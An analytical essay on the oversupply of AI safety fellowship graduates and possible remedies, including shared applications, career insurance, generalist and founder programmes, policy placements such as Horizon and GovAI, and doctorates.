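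Telling applicants they came close is informative only if most applicants aren't told this. Almost all the organisations in the comparison told everyone to reapply. SPAR tells all applicants that the difference between those it accepts and those it rejects can be small, which is true for some of them but may encourage the rest to keep trying. The MATS fellow found it hollow when programmes claimed to be impressed by a profile they had just rejected. The fellow suggests that programmes instead write a letter of recommendation giving the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the rejection, which other programmes could then use. Because such a letter takes staff time, programmes would probably write one only for people they wanted to recommend. But the applicants who would save the most time by stopping need to hear that they weren't close, and few organisations seem willing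 to tell them.

### Shared applications

Programmes have begun to share parts of the application process. MATS and Astra accept the same coding score and references, which saved yeedrag two hours. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed applications for its career transition funding jointly with BlueDot.

Sharing only the general form would save relatively little time. yeedrag spent 13 hours on the initial forms for six of the programmes, all except SPAR. Replacing those with one four-hour form would have saved nine hours out of 61. Most of the time went on mentors' questions, work tests and a five-hour research exercise, which are harder to share because they differ between programmes.

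Programmes would save more time by sharing decisions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that applicants who narrowly miss out at one programme go straight to the second round at another. Another proposal is a common first stage that would reject people with very little chance before they wrote anything for a particular programme. One bad judgement could then count against someone at every programme, whereas separate applications give them several chances. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that a shared database is in development, but expresses doubt that programmes would trust each other's judgement and raises the question of data protection. The MATS fellow thinks that only the largest programmes could get the rest to cooperate. If applying took less time, more people might also apply, which would use up some of the time saved.

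### Insurance for failed attempts

Some people would leave part of the burden on applicants and trainees. In a comment on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, one reader argued that hurdles help to select people who are really committed, but conceded that family obligations can stop committed people too. Marais also wondered whether a field with so few donors should select people who can withstand uncertainty. But savings help people withstand it as much as commitment does, and programme staff who see only the people who remain can't easily tell whether they have selected for commitment or savings.

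*The case for EA Endeavour Career Insurance* proposes a form of income insurance in which a grant for a risky project would come with an option on a second grant, to pay for the move back to other work if the project failed. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* are the nearest thing now available, but they pay for the attempt and don't guarantee anything afterwards. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, about $63,000 each, and the application form takes around 45 minutes.

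A guarantee for fellows needn't be very expensive. Suppose a fellowship promised $15,000 to any graduate who had looked for AI safety work for six months without finding it, and 40% of graduates claimed the money. The guarantee would cost $6,000 per fellow, or about 15% on top of MATS's $39,000. One objection the proposal discusses is that some people might put less effort into their search, but a six-month wait and proof of applications would limit this.

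If programmes had to pay these claims from their own budgets, they would bear some of the cost of training people whom nobody hires. They could keep growing as long as their graduates found jobs and would have a financial reason to shrink if graduates didn't, so no funder would have to guess the right intake for the whole field. But programmes would also have a reason to prefer candidates who were already likely to find jobs, and to steer graduates towards any job that counted as AI safety work, so somebody else would have to decide which jobs qualified. The insurance would not help rejected applicants, because there are far too many of them to cover. Paying even $1,000 to each of the 4,900 people turned away in the first example would cost $49,000 for every place filled.

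## Steering graduates towards founding and running organisations

Some people who can't get research jobs might be better suited to other work the field needs, such as managing staff, running programmes or starting organisations. In August 2025, Clay argued that the field was training the wrong mix of people. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three of them were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

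### What research tests filter out

Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and talked to several leaders of AI safety organisations. Most of them agreed that research was not where the field most needed new people. Clay also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who most wanted to recruit people with skills such as leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. That survey covered the whole movement, not only AI safety, so it is weak evidence of what AI safety needs.

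A fellowship that picks the best 5% of researchers turns away people who would have been excellent at something else. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places and the programme tests only research ability. If research ability is unrelated to management ability, the programme will admit about one of the 20 best managers. Even if those 20 are four times as likely to get in as the average applicant, it will admit about four and reject 16. Clay adds that many of the people who now run organisations or do advocacy first had to prove themselves as researchers, so the field probably gets their second-best skill.

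These rejections would matter less if good managers could enter some other way. Clay thinks employers treat a research fellowship as proof that someone cares about the mission, even for jobs that involve no research. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior management post. One did MATS, became a safety researcher and rose to research manager. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expects employers to favour the first because that person looks more committed.

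A reader with a lot of hiring experience would also choose the first applicant, but for a different reason. This reader had taught technical people to be adequate managers, and didn't think the second applicant could be taught enough to judge which research should take priority. A former civil servant agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of the students dropped out.

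This is convincing for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but it applies much less to a head of operations, a fundraiser or someone who runs a fellowship. Employers who can train researchers to manage also may not do so. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and found that new managers typically get no training and learn by trial and error.

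The hiring manager also conceded part of Clay's case. They had hired four people who looked less committed than either imaginary applicant, and thought a different person reading the CVs might have missed two or three of them. They also said that MATS fellows have an advantage because employers know what doing well at MATS looks like, while a generalist's good record somewhere unfamiliar may go unnoticed.

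### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists had replaced researchers as the field's biggest shortage. They drew on two years of running programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior people. They reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements. They claimed only that generalists are harder to hire than researchers, not that they matter more.

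The core requirements were commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Kairos and Constellation accept that employers can hire accountants, lawyers and human-resources staff from outside the field. But they think that people who manage programmes or find talent need to understand AI safety well enough to notice opportunities an outsider would miss. Two of the three requirements favour people who are already in the field. Employers have many willing generalists to choose from but few they already trust. This helps to explain how the shortage can exist alongside people like Marais, who had the skills that career advisers said were needed but still had no paid work after six months.

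Organisations could train their own generalists, but many seem reluctant to. One of Clay's readers suggested that a trainee's weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas bad operations work can damage an organisation. For example, a trainee who forgets to run the payroll causes trouble for everybody. So generalists need experience to get hired, but usually can't get it without a job. This is the best argument for a programme that provides that experience.

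It's less clear that the field needs large numbers of generalists. McAleese's headcount implies about 200 non-technical openings a year, including policy jobs, and non-research programmes already train about 300 fellows. If programmes gave a tenth of their 2,000 to 2,500 research places to generalists instead, 500 to 550 graduates would compete for those openings. Employers would have a better choice of candidates, but many of the graduates would still be unemployed.

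Kairos and Constellation put the workforce at a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers, whereas McAleese counted 600 technical staff. They don't explain their figures. If they're right, the field has many more research jobs than McAleese's count suggests, and the surplus of researchers is smaller.

Generalists could do more to reduce the surplus by enabling organisations to hire other people. Żurek points out that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. If 100 such people each made room for three, they would create 300 research posts, compared with about 186 technical openings a year now. Nobody has measured the effect, and it depends on organisations having the money to hire and enough senior researchers to supervise the new staff. Still, the example suggests that a few very good operators would help unemployed researchers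 more than a large new programme for generalists would.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency alongside their diagnosis. They planned to bring 15 to 30 people to Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents would spend the first few weeks meeting people and writing project proposals, then carry out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. Some could stay for another three months. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within a year of the residency ending.

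This design gets round organisations' reluctance to give beginners important work. A resident can organise a workshop without putting a potential employer's work at risk, and if it goes well, the resident has something to show employers.

The first cohort had 27 residents. Some worked for a particular person or organisation. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting an organisation, and mostly worked on recruiting. Two others helped the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, launch a long report by checking some of its modelling and looking for bugs on its website. Matthew Kenney built a platform for interviewing AI models about their own welfare. Chanden Climaco planned a weekend at which 40 champion debaters would hear the case for working on AI safety.

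*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the work of 25 residents. By a rough count, two-thirds of them were mainly recruiting, training or matching other people, which isn't surprising, since both organisers are field-builders. The programme was meant to relieve the shortage of generalists, but much of what it has produced so far is more programmes. If those attract more beginners who want research jobs, they will make the surplus worse.

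The two projects that Larkin listed in November as products of the residency mostly avoid this problem, since neither adds to the queue of beginners. M3, which began as a way of matching people in AI security without mentors, had become a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. The Longitude DC Intensive gives 15 technical people who are already in AI safety eight days in Washington to explore policy careers. Bryan Sukidi's project, Talent Commons, should also help people who are already trained. It is a database where programmes and employers share information about consenting applicants, and MATS, Constellation and Kairos were piloting it by late summer.

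It's too early to judge the residency by its own standard. Residents have until the end of August 2027 to find jobs, and the organisers hadn't published placement figures by early December. Even if the placement rate is high, it will matter where residents work. If most join Kairos, Constellation or programmes started by other residents, the residency will have trained people mainly for jobs in training.

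Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by early September, and wanted 18 by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for two years. Kairos reports that others have followed it since April, with new generalist programmes and many people moving over from research. If so, the figure of zero to five qualified applicants may already be out of date.

So far the field has added places for generalists without taking any away from researchers. Kairos expects to admit well over 500 of 6,000 applicants to the latest round of SPAR, its part-time and mostly research programme, and wants it to keep growing. Supporters of redirection could argue that new money lets the field train both groups. Mentors must still choose how to divide their time, though generalists and researchers often need different mentors.

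Kairos also now estimates that the best beginners in its programmes take five to nine months to become useful, down from one to three years. The estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of the student organisers it supports. Kairos thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency, and some are leaving university or well-paid jobs to move faster. Some of the extra speed therefore comes from trainees taking bigger risks, and many who take those risks will not be in the top tenth.

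### Kidd's case for founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd treats the gap between applications and employment as a reason to support founders, because they can create the jobs that generalists usually need someone else to create. Kidd wants the field to be able to grow 10 to 100-fold in eight years. At the 25% yearly growth that Kidd reports for working researchers, it would grow about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%.

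Kidd gives several reasons why the field has too few founders. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, which doesn't help them win over investors or launch products. Researchers get more status than founders, and often better pay and access to offices and advisers. Funders have sometimes deliberately held back new organisations because they thought fast growth was risky. Kidd's remedies include more attention to founders from podcasts and career advisers, and calls for funding proposals specifically for new organisations.

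In support of founding, one commenter pointed out that someone who takes an existing job adds only the difference between what they and the runner-up would achieve, while a founder may create an organisation, with all its jobs, that nobody else would have started. This largely answers the worry that graduates displace each other. The argument fails if the founder's grant would otherwise have let an existing organisation hire as many people, but that is probably less of a problem than it was, because funding is growing faster than staff.

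The number of founders needed is the bigger difficulty. The estimate of 386 openings a year already includes 276 at new organisations, so founding at the recent pace won't reduce the surplus. Doubling that pace would bring the total to 662 openings a year and raise the share of research fellows who could get one from 15–19% to 26–33%. The rise would be slow, because new organisations take years to reach full size.

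Kidd mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, and McAleese counted about 1,100 staff, which suggests an average of around seven people each. To employ 80% of this year's research fellows, the field would need roughly 170 to 230 extra organisations of that size, and as many again next year. Żurek guesses that people now found in the low tens each year. So founders could meaningfully reduce the surplus, but no plausible number of them could remove it.

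### Objections to encouraging founders

Neel Nanda replied to Kidd that founding a good AI safety organisation is very hard and that people should generally work in the field first. Founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, have no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. Nanda thought this applied most to research organisations, but also to field-building. An inexperienced founder could team up with an experienced one, but Nanda struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

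Another commenter asked whether Apollo had started with anyone like that. Apollo's founder credits MATS with the organisation's existence, so it may be a counterexample, though one success doesn't show how many similar attempts would fail. Kidd said the essay wasn't mainly aimed at junior people and recommended pairing someone strong in operations with someone strong in technical work.

If Nanda is right, telling this year's graduates to become founders will do little for this year's surplus. Experienced researchers are best placed to found organisations now, but employers also want them as supervisors. If a researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start an organisation that employs seven people two years later, the field may lose three places for beginners straight away, and some of the seven new posts will go to people with experience. That still looks worthwhile if the new organisation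 survives, but beginners will find it harder to get a place in the meantime.

Habryka thought that scale was a reason against Kidd's position, because someone who only wants the field to get bigger should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take on many people and help to recruit more. Habryka thinks the results of doing this would often be quite bad, but pointed out that Kidd doesn't. Kidd answered that a great founder would do more for the growth of safety research by starting a research organisation or training programme than by working at a large organisation.

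That may be true of great founders, but most graduates aren't great founders, and they need organisations that are hiring. An existing organisation can create jobs without a new founder. If Kairos reaches 18 staff this year, it will have added 15 posts, as many as two new organisations of average size would provide. To grow like that, an organisation needs money and people who can manage, so generalists are needed here too.

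Other critics were more worried about what new organisations would do. Habryka thought that founders of AI safety nonprofits need a better understanding of the problem than ordinary entrepreneurs need of theirs, because they can't rely on customers for feedback. They should show that understanding by writing in public or by working under someone who has it. Otherwise, Habryka expected young founders to end up making loosely safety-related practice tasks for training AI models and selling them to the big labs. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two.

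Investors don't solve this problem, because they find out whether customers will pay, which for an AI safety company may have little to do with whether the product reduces the risk. One commenter thought it was very difficult to come up with AI safety ideas that investors would fund, and expected that trying would produce ideas that sound good but don't help. Kidd named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as a company that seemed to both attract investors and help with safety.

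Another commenter was more sceptical of people who want to lead a large organisation than of researchers who reluctantly hire a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. Reluctant founders at least start with a particular piece of work, but Kidd's proposals to raise the status of founders would probably attract more people who want to lead.

New organisations may also duplicate existing ones. One commenter agreed that the field undervalues building things, but saw little point in a fifth company that evaluates AI models or a fourth that studies their internals, since people who want to do that work can join the companies that already do it. Founders are usually advised to show a pitch to many people and adjust it to their comments. The commenter thought this encourages duplication, because founders end up with an idea that everybody already has and miss the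 problems most in need of a new organisation, which are the ones nobody has noticed.

For someone looking for work, a fifth evaluation company is as good as the first. Duplication is therefore a weaker objection to Kidd's claim that founders ease the surplus than to the claim that they make the world safer. A fifth evaluator may also do useful work. Once Illinois requires independent audits in 2028, AI companies will need auditors, and regulators may welcome several that don't all depend on the same few customers. But if the main benefit of a new organisation is that it employs ten people, a funder could get the same result more cheaply by expanding an existing one.

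Kidd was less worried than the critics about founders doing harm, because so much money and effort already goes into making AI more powerful that one more startup would add little. Kidd made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for an advocacy group that poisons the debate. The first exception is important, because Habryka objected to counting only successful founders on the grounds that people worried about AI risk had started some of the leading labs. An incubator that teaches people to raise money can't control how they use that skill ten years later.

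### What incubators offer, and whom they admit

Żurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Nobody has published how many organisations start each year or how many survive, and no incubator appears to have reported a shortage of promising applicants. Żurek guessed that the field could use more founders, but it might equally have enough founders and too little support for them. The programmes' offerings give some indication of which is true.

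MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes the programme closest to an ordinary fellowship. MATS started this track in autumn 2026 because it thought there were more good ideas than people to lead them. Fellows work with a mentor who has founded or run an organisation. Some mentors let fellows spend the first week or two deciding what to do, while others want people with a lot of experience. Few recent graduates of a research programme would qualify for one stream, which asks for something like five years at a top consultancy with fast promotion, early employment at a startup that grew, or a record of leading an AI safety fellowship.

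Catalyze Impact helps people at an earlier stage. Its *AI safety incubation program* offered founders of technical research organisations a chance to try working with possible co-founders, advice from mentors, and a stipend if they asked for one. Its *AI safety seed funding network* introduces new nonprofits to donors, with three to six proposals in each round. Other incubators support companies. Manifund and Mox's *Surplus*, which ran from July to October 2026, planned to take about ten founders of software startups and invest $100,000 at a valuation of at most $2 million, which implies a stake of at least 5%. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of support for founders, lists Seldon Lab, a 12-week programme in San Francisco for companies at a similar stage.

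| Programme | Length | Whom it admits | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS founding track | 10–12 weeks | People who want to start something, with or without a fixed plan | $1,250 a week |
| Surplus | 12 weeks | About ten founders of software startups | $100,000 in exchange for a stake |
| Catalyze Impact | Varies | Founders, including those looking for a partner | Stipend on request, and introductions to donors who give about $50,000–300,000 |
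| MATS Residency, incubation track | 6–24 months | Researchers with their own agenda | $155,000–285,000 a year |
| Constellation Founders Residency | 6 months | Three to six teams with a tested plan | None, but introductions to funders who give $250,000 or more |

The earlier Constellation Incubator welcomed founders who were still working out their idea, but the residency that starts in January 2027 will admit only founders who have settled on a plan and tested it with people who know the subject. Most of them will probably have funding already. Constellation says that people exploring ideas have plenty of support, and that the hard part comes later, when a founder has a plan and perhaps some money but lacks staff, contacts and honest criticism. The residency provides desks, a regular adviser and help with hiring, but no money, and Constellation takes no stake in the organisation.

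This suggests that aspiring founders aren't the scarcest resource, at least in Berkeley. Kairos partly disagrees. It sees a large gap in support for people who know the field well and want to start non-technical projects, and it plans to open its own incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Each organisation describes a need that its own programme meets, so neither is impartial.

Kidd's experience supports Constellation's emphasis on contacts. Kidd says MATS would have found it hard to expand without the people Kidd met at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, organised by Habryka's Lightcone.

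Incubators are also small compared with the number of graduates. Constellation's three to six teams can each bring up to four people, so at most 24 will work there. Catalyze Impact has incubated about 15 organisations, including 11 in its pilot in the winter of 2024–25. If all 15 reached seven staff, they would employ 105 people. Most have raised six- or seven-figure sums, but that mainly shows funders' approval, which is the measure that Habryka and others distrust.

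Incubators could settle part of this argument with figures they already have on how many applicant teams meet their standard. Constellation, for example, closed applications for its January residency on 15 November and was due to send acceptances in early December. If it had to turn away 20 teams that met its standard, the field needs more places for founders, but if it struggled to find three, Kidd is right that the field needs more founders.

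## Sending graduates into government, policy institutes and universities

Governments and universities already have jobs and pay for them out of their own budgets, so graduates don't have to wait for founders to create them. McAleese counted the staff of AI safety organisations, so the estimate of 386 openings a year leaves out most posts in congressional offices, ministries and computer science departments. If even a small share of those posts suited people from AI safety programmes, the surplus of graduates would be much less worrying.

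### What policy employers look for

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guesses that the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. At least a few of these fellowships left places empty despite having plenty of applicants, so more applicants from the research side may help only if they are better prepared.

Żurek drew up a list of useful skills from five posts about governance work. They include knowing how government operates (which agencies exist, how regulation works and how to get something through a bureaucracy), writing memos, getting on with people who disagree with each other, and accepting partial wins. Research fellowships teach little of this, but they do teach another skill on the list, applying technical knowledge to policy. Few people have both technical knowledge and governance skills, and Żurek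 mentions unpublished data that suggest high demand for those who do. Technical graduates still need the governance skills, which are hard to learn from reading and which employers often expect people to have picked up in an internship or similar placement.

Nobody knows how many such people employers would hire. Żurek found "close to zero" public information on hiring needs at policy organisations, and the fullest account dates from 2023.

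### Citizenship, clearance and place

Policy jobs also exclude people for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. People working on US policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those working on EU policy probably have to live in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. A commenter on Żurek's review added that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and the few open to people elsewhere are for technical applicants.

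These limits compound. Suppose 2,000 people finish research fellowships, half of them are US citizens, half of those would move to Washington, and a quarter of those have two years of relevant work experience, which leaves 125 people. All three shares are guesses, and a funder should find out the real ones before trying to send researchers to Washington.

The US government wants more people who understand AI. In mid-2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that places technology experts in government, launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get them into federal offices quickly. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says that some agencies with important new duties have few or no full-time staff working on AI, so one more expert can noticeably expand what an office can do.

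But most of this urgent demand is for people with experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists US citizenship, relevant work experience (typically at least two to six years) and preferably a clearance. Pay starts at $170,000, which also suggests that Horizon hopes to attract experienced people. Experience in AI evaluations and expertise from self-study both count, so a MATS graduate who had already worked for a few years might get in, but a 23-year-old who had just finished a first fellowship probably wouldn't.

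Security clearances also cause delays. The intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, which can take a year or more. Some AI work is unclassified at the Department of Energy, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which tests AI models for the Commerce Department), so those offices look like better places for a newcomer to start.

Horizon also describes two federal schemes that could matter more than its own. US Tech Force, which gives technologists fixed terms in government, is recruiting about 1,000 people. That is more than twice the estimated number of yearly openings in AI safety, although the Tech Force jobs cover all kinds of technology. The government also plans an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a vetted pool of outside experts whom agencies can call on for help. This resembles the reserve that some field-builders want to keep, except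 that members of the government's reserve would presumably have other work between requests.

Shortages of expertise don't always lead to hiring. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency received several new AI duties in 2026 after losing about a third of its staff in a year. Responsibilities also move quickly between agencies. The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026 and was leading parts of it by the summer, so preparing people for a single office is risky.

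### How Horizon places people

Horizon's main fellowship takes people who are new to policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write for it, in part-time remote training that can fit around a job. In April and May they approach offices they would like to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. They usually start work in the summer.

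Horizon pays the salary and the host organisation directs the work, so an office can take on a fellow without a vacancy or a budget for one. This makes it more likely that the fellow adds to the number of people working on the subject instead of displacing another candidate. Paying salaries also makes the programme expensive. A mid-level fellow gets $130,000 for the year, plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development, which is about as much as MATS spends on stipends and computing for four fellows. Unlike the MATS fellows, though, the Horizon fellow spends that year doing a policy job.

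Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship. These figures are much better than those of most research programmes, but the programme is small. According to Horizon's January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far.

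According to the same advertisement, staff capacity is the biggest obstacle to growth. Here too, a good operations hire might help unemployed graduates more than another well-qualified applicant would.

People with less than about three years of full-time experience and no doctorate can join the programme only as junior fellows, who serve for six months at think tanks. The places in Congress and federal agencies go to people further on in their careers. Horizon also recruits doctors, historians and lawyers as well as engineers, so it is not known how many of the 35 come from AI safety programmes.

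Horizon also runs the cheaper Career Accelerator, which offers part-time remote training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises it to mid-career professionals changing fields, graduate students and professors who want to do policy projects alongside research, and policy staff turning to AI. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, who received about $400,000 in grants, or less than $7,000 each on average. Horizon wants to reach 100 to 150 people a year or more. The accelerator helps participants compete for policy jobs but doesn't place them, so it adds more to the supply of candidates than to the number of posts.

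### Does a good placement reduce risk?

Some critics accept that Horizon places people well but doubt that this makes anyone safer. Samin warned in *Samin's Shortform* that many people in AI safety hadn't realised that Horizon's people are not "x-risk-pilled" (convinced that existential risk from AI is a pressing danger). Samin later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon's people.

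One commenter replied that Horizon doesn't claim to focus on existential risk, and that doing so secretly would be deceitful. The commenter thought donors should instead ask how far technology policy expertise, as Horizon understands it, leads to the outcomes they care about. The commenter accepted that it might contribute little to those outcomes or even work against them, but doubted that a rival institute devoted to existential risk could place people nearly as well.

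Michael Dickens went further. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he put Horizon under "Would not fund" and gave a 55% chance that it does more harm than good. That is close to even odds, so it is stronger evidence of how little outsiders can see than of Horizon's effects. Another commenter in Samin's thread cited Dickens's review but remained unsure, because several people whose judgement they respected had recommended donating.

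Horizon's defenders mostly judge its success by where fellows work shortly after the programme and how good they seem to people who have looked into it. One defender, who had recommended Horizon to donors, argued that fellows' public writing is a poor guide to any talent programme's value, and admitted that they could share little evidence of fellows' quality. Dickens replied that he accepted the fellows' talent and placement, but worried that they might not use their positions to reduce existential risk, and argued that their public writing is relevant to that question.

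The defender is right that publications miss much of what aides do, since a congressional aide's best work may be a paragraph in a bill that carries a senator's name. But because that work is uncredited, readers can't tell from a job title whether the aide wrote a useful paragraph, a harmful one or nothing about AI. A former donor suspected that most staffers have no time to concentrate on any one issue. Horizon could find out more by asking host offices, in confidence, what fellows worked on and which decisions they affected.

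Even if the trouble is that too few fellows care about catastrophic risk, sending more graduates of AI safety programmes might not change much, because the host decides what a fellow works on. Someone who spent a year on broadband subsidies would still learn how a bill gets through committee, which could be valuable if they later returned to AI. Counting that as a success would need the same caution as MATS's claim about alumni who leave the field with useful skills.

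### What GovAI's fellows produce, and where they go

GovAI's three-month fellowships are closer to ordinary AI safety training. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* says research fellows spend the first week or two choosing a topic, then work towards an output such as a report, journal article or blog post. GovAI now also offers a track for people who don't want to be researchers. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists earlier projects, including policy memos for live policy development, a training programme for policymakers and a series of events. Some projects came from outside partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows on this track earn £12,000 for the three months.

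The applied track gives researchers some of the practical experience that policy employers want, without the citizenship rules of a government job. GovAI can sponsor short-term visas, and it lists operations, communications, programme management and policy engagement among the roles most in demand. But fellows don't work inside a government department, so they lack much of the knowledge at the top of Żurek's list.

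A record 74 people took part in GovAI's fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists another 16. GovAI can hire few of them. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and if all six extra posts had gone to that year's fellows, GovAI would have hired 8% of them.

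Most fellows therefore have to find work elsewhere. GovAI names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute as destinations for people from its programmes in 2025, but the list doesn't show how often people get such jobs. Some people do more than one policy fellowship. Nine of the alumni in Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* had done both GovAI's and IAPS's.

One recent example is Calvin Duff, a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026). Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and then, at GovAI, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. Duff moved from diplomacy into AI, rather than from AI research into government. That may be the easier move, since Duff already had the experience that takes longest to acquire. But giving places to people like Duff leaves fewer for unemployed research graduates.

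People also move on from government. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a former fellow who pursued opportunities with the United Nations and the US government, led an international report on AI safety while at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Others start organisations. GovAI's *Open Positions* mentions the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international discussions, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for frontier labs. Habryka had predicted that young founders would end up doing roughly what Trajectory Labs does.

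### A doctorate as a place to wait and learn

Universities could keep people for much longer than a three-month fellowship. EA Crux Project's *AI Safety Training Programs*, an online reference guide, estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years. The student has a supervisor throughout and finishes with the research experience that many employers want. If the supervisor is a professor from outside AI safety, the field gains a supervisor without taking one away from another trainee. A postdoctoral post could do the same over a shorter period for someone with a doctorate.

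Suppose 100 fellowship graduates a year started five-year doctorates. By the fifth year, 500 would be enrolled at once. There would be 100 fewer people looking for jobs in each of the first five years, and in the sixth year the first 100 would return to the job market. By then, if the field's technical staff had kept growing by 21% a year, there would be about 480 technical openings a year, up from 186. But if fellowships had grown at the same rate, competition would be as stiff as before, and the returning graduates' only advantage would be their extra experience.

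The best example of outside funding is the SAINTS doctoral centre at the University of York, which is paid for by UKRI, the British government's research funder. The EA Crux Project describes it as the UK's first doctoral training centre focused specifically on AI safety. It brings together computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics, which could suit graduates who want to work on governance. Its listed focus is "Safe Autonomy", so someone who wants to study deception in language models would need to check that a supervisor there works on it.

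Funding is harder to find in the United States. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. Many groups turn to philanthropists instead, and some of Coefficient Giving's AI grants go to universities. If the same donors pay for a doctorate, the student still gets longer training, but the field gains little new money and the student still depends on the field's funders.

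A student can also get a stipend from a general machine-learning grant, but must then follow the supervisor's priorities, which may mean spending years on a subject with little bearing on catastrophic risk. Students can in turn influence what academics study. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had drawn some language-processing academics into mechanistic interpretability.

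### Would universities make the field less insular?

AI safety's habit of training, funding and hiring its own people has advantages. An independent researcher told Transformer that taking on someone they already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. But the same Transformer article argues that a small group whose members fund, live with and date each other can mistake groupthink for truth.

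One of the article's examples is mechanistic interpretability, a common subject in fellowships. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to the field reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. The article also cites a paper comparing research on "scheming" AI systems to studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. A sceptical supervisor might catch mistakes like these in the first month, but a fellow whose mentor shares the same assumptions might never hear the objection.

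University researchers can also publish without a company's permission. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people started.

A doctorate also helps with policy careers. Horizon accepts one in place of three years' work experience, so a graduate who would otherwise qualify only for a think tank becomes eligible for Congress or a federal agency. People with doctorates may also benefit from some of the public's trust in scientists.

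For people who expect powerful AI soon, the main drawback of a doctorate is how long it takes. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, by which time some forecasters expect AI to have surpassed the best human experts. Doctoral students do research throughout and can leave early for an urgent job, but academic publishing is slow. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere.

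Limited access to models hinders research that requires looking inside the newest systems much more than it hinders work on theory, law or publicly available models. No university can afford to train a frontier model, which took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

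Universities may not be short of applicants either. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said academia was "not hurting for students". A fellowship graduate who applies for a doctorate could again be competing with many others for a place.

### How many people each route could take

| Route | Places a year | What a place provides | Main limit for new graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 35 in 2026 | Full-time policy placement | Beginners can go only to think tanks |
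| Horizon Career Accelerator | 100–150 planned | Part-time training and possible grants | No post at the end |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Not stated | Full-time federal placement | US citizens, usually with experience |
| US Tech Force | About 1,000 sought | Fixed-term federal job | Covers technology of every kind |
| GovAI fellowships | 74 in 2025 | Three months of training | No post at the end |
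| York doctoral centre | Not stated | Several years of doctoral training | Needs a suitable supervisor |

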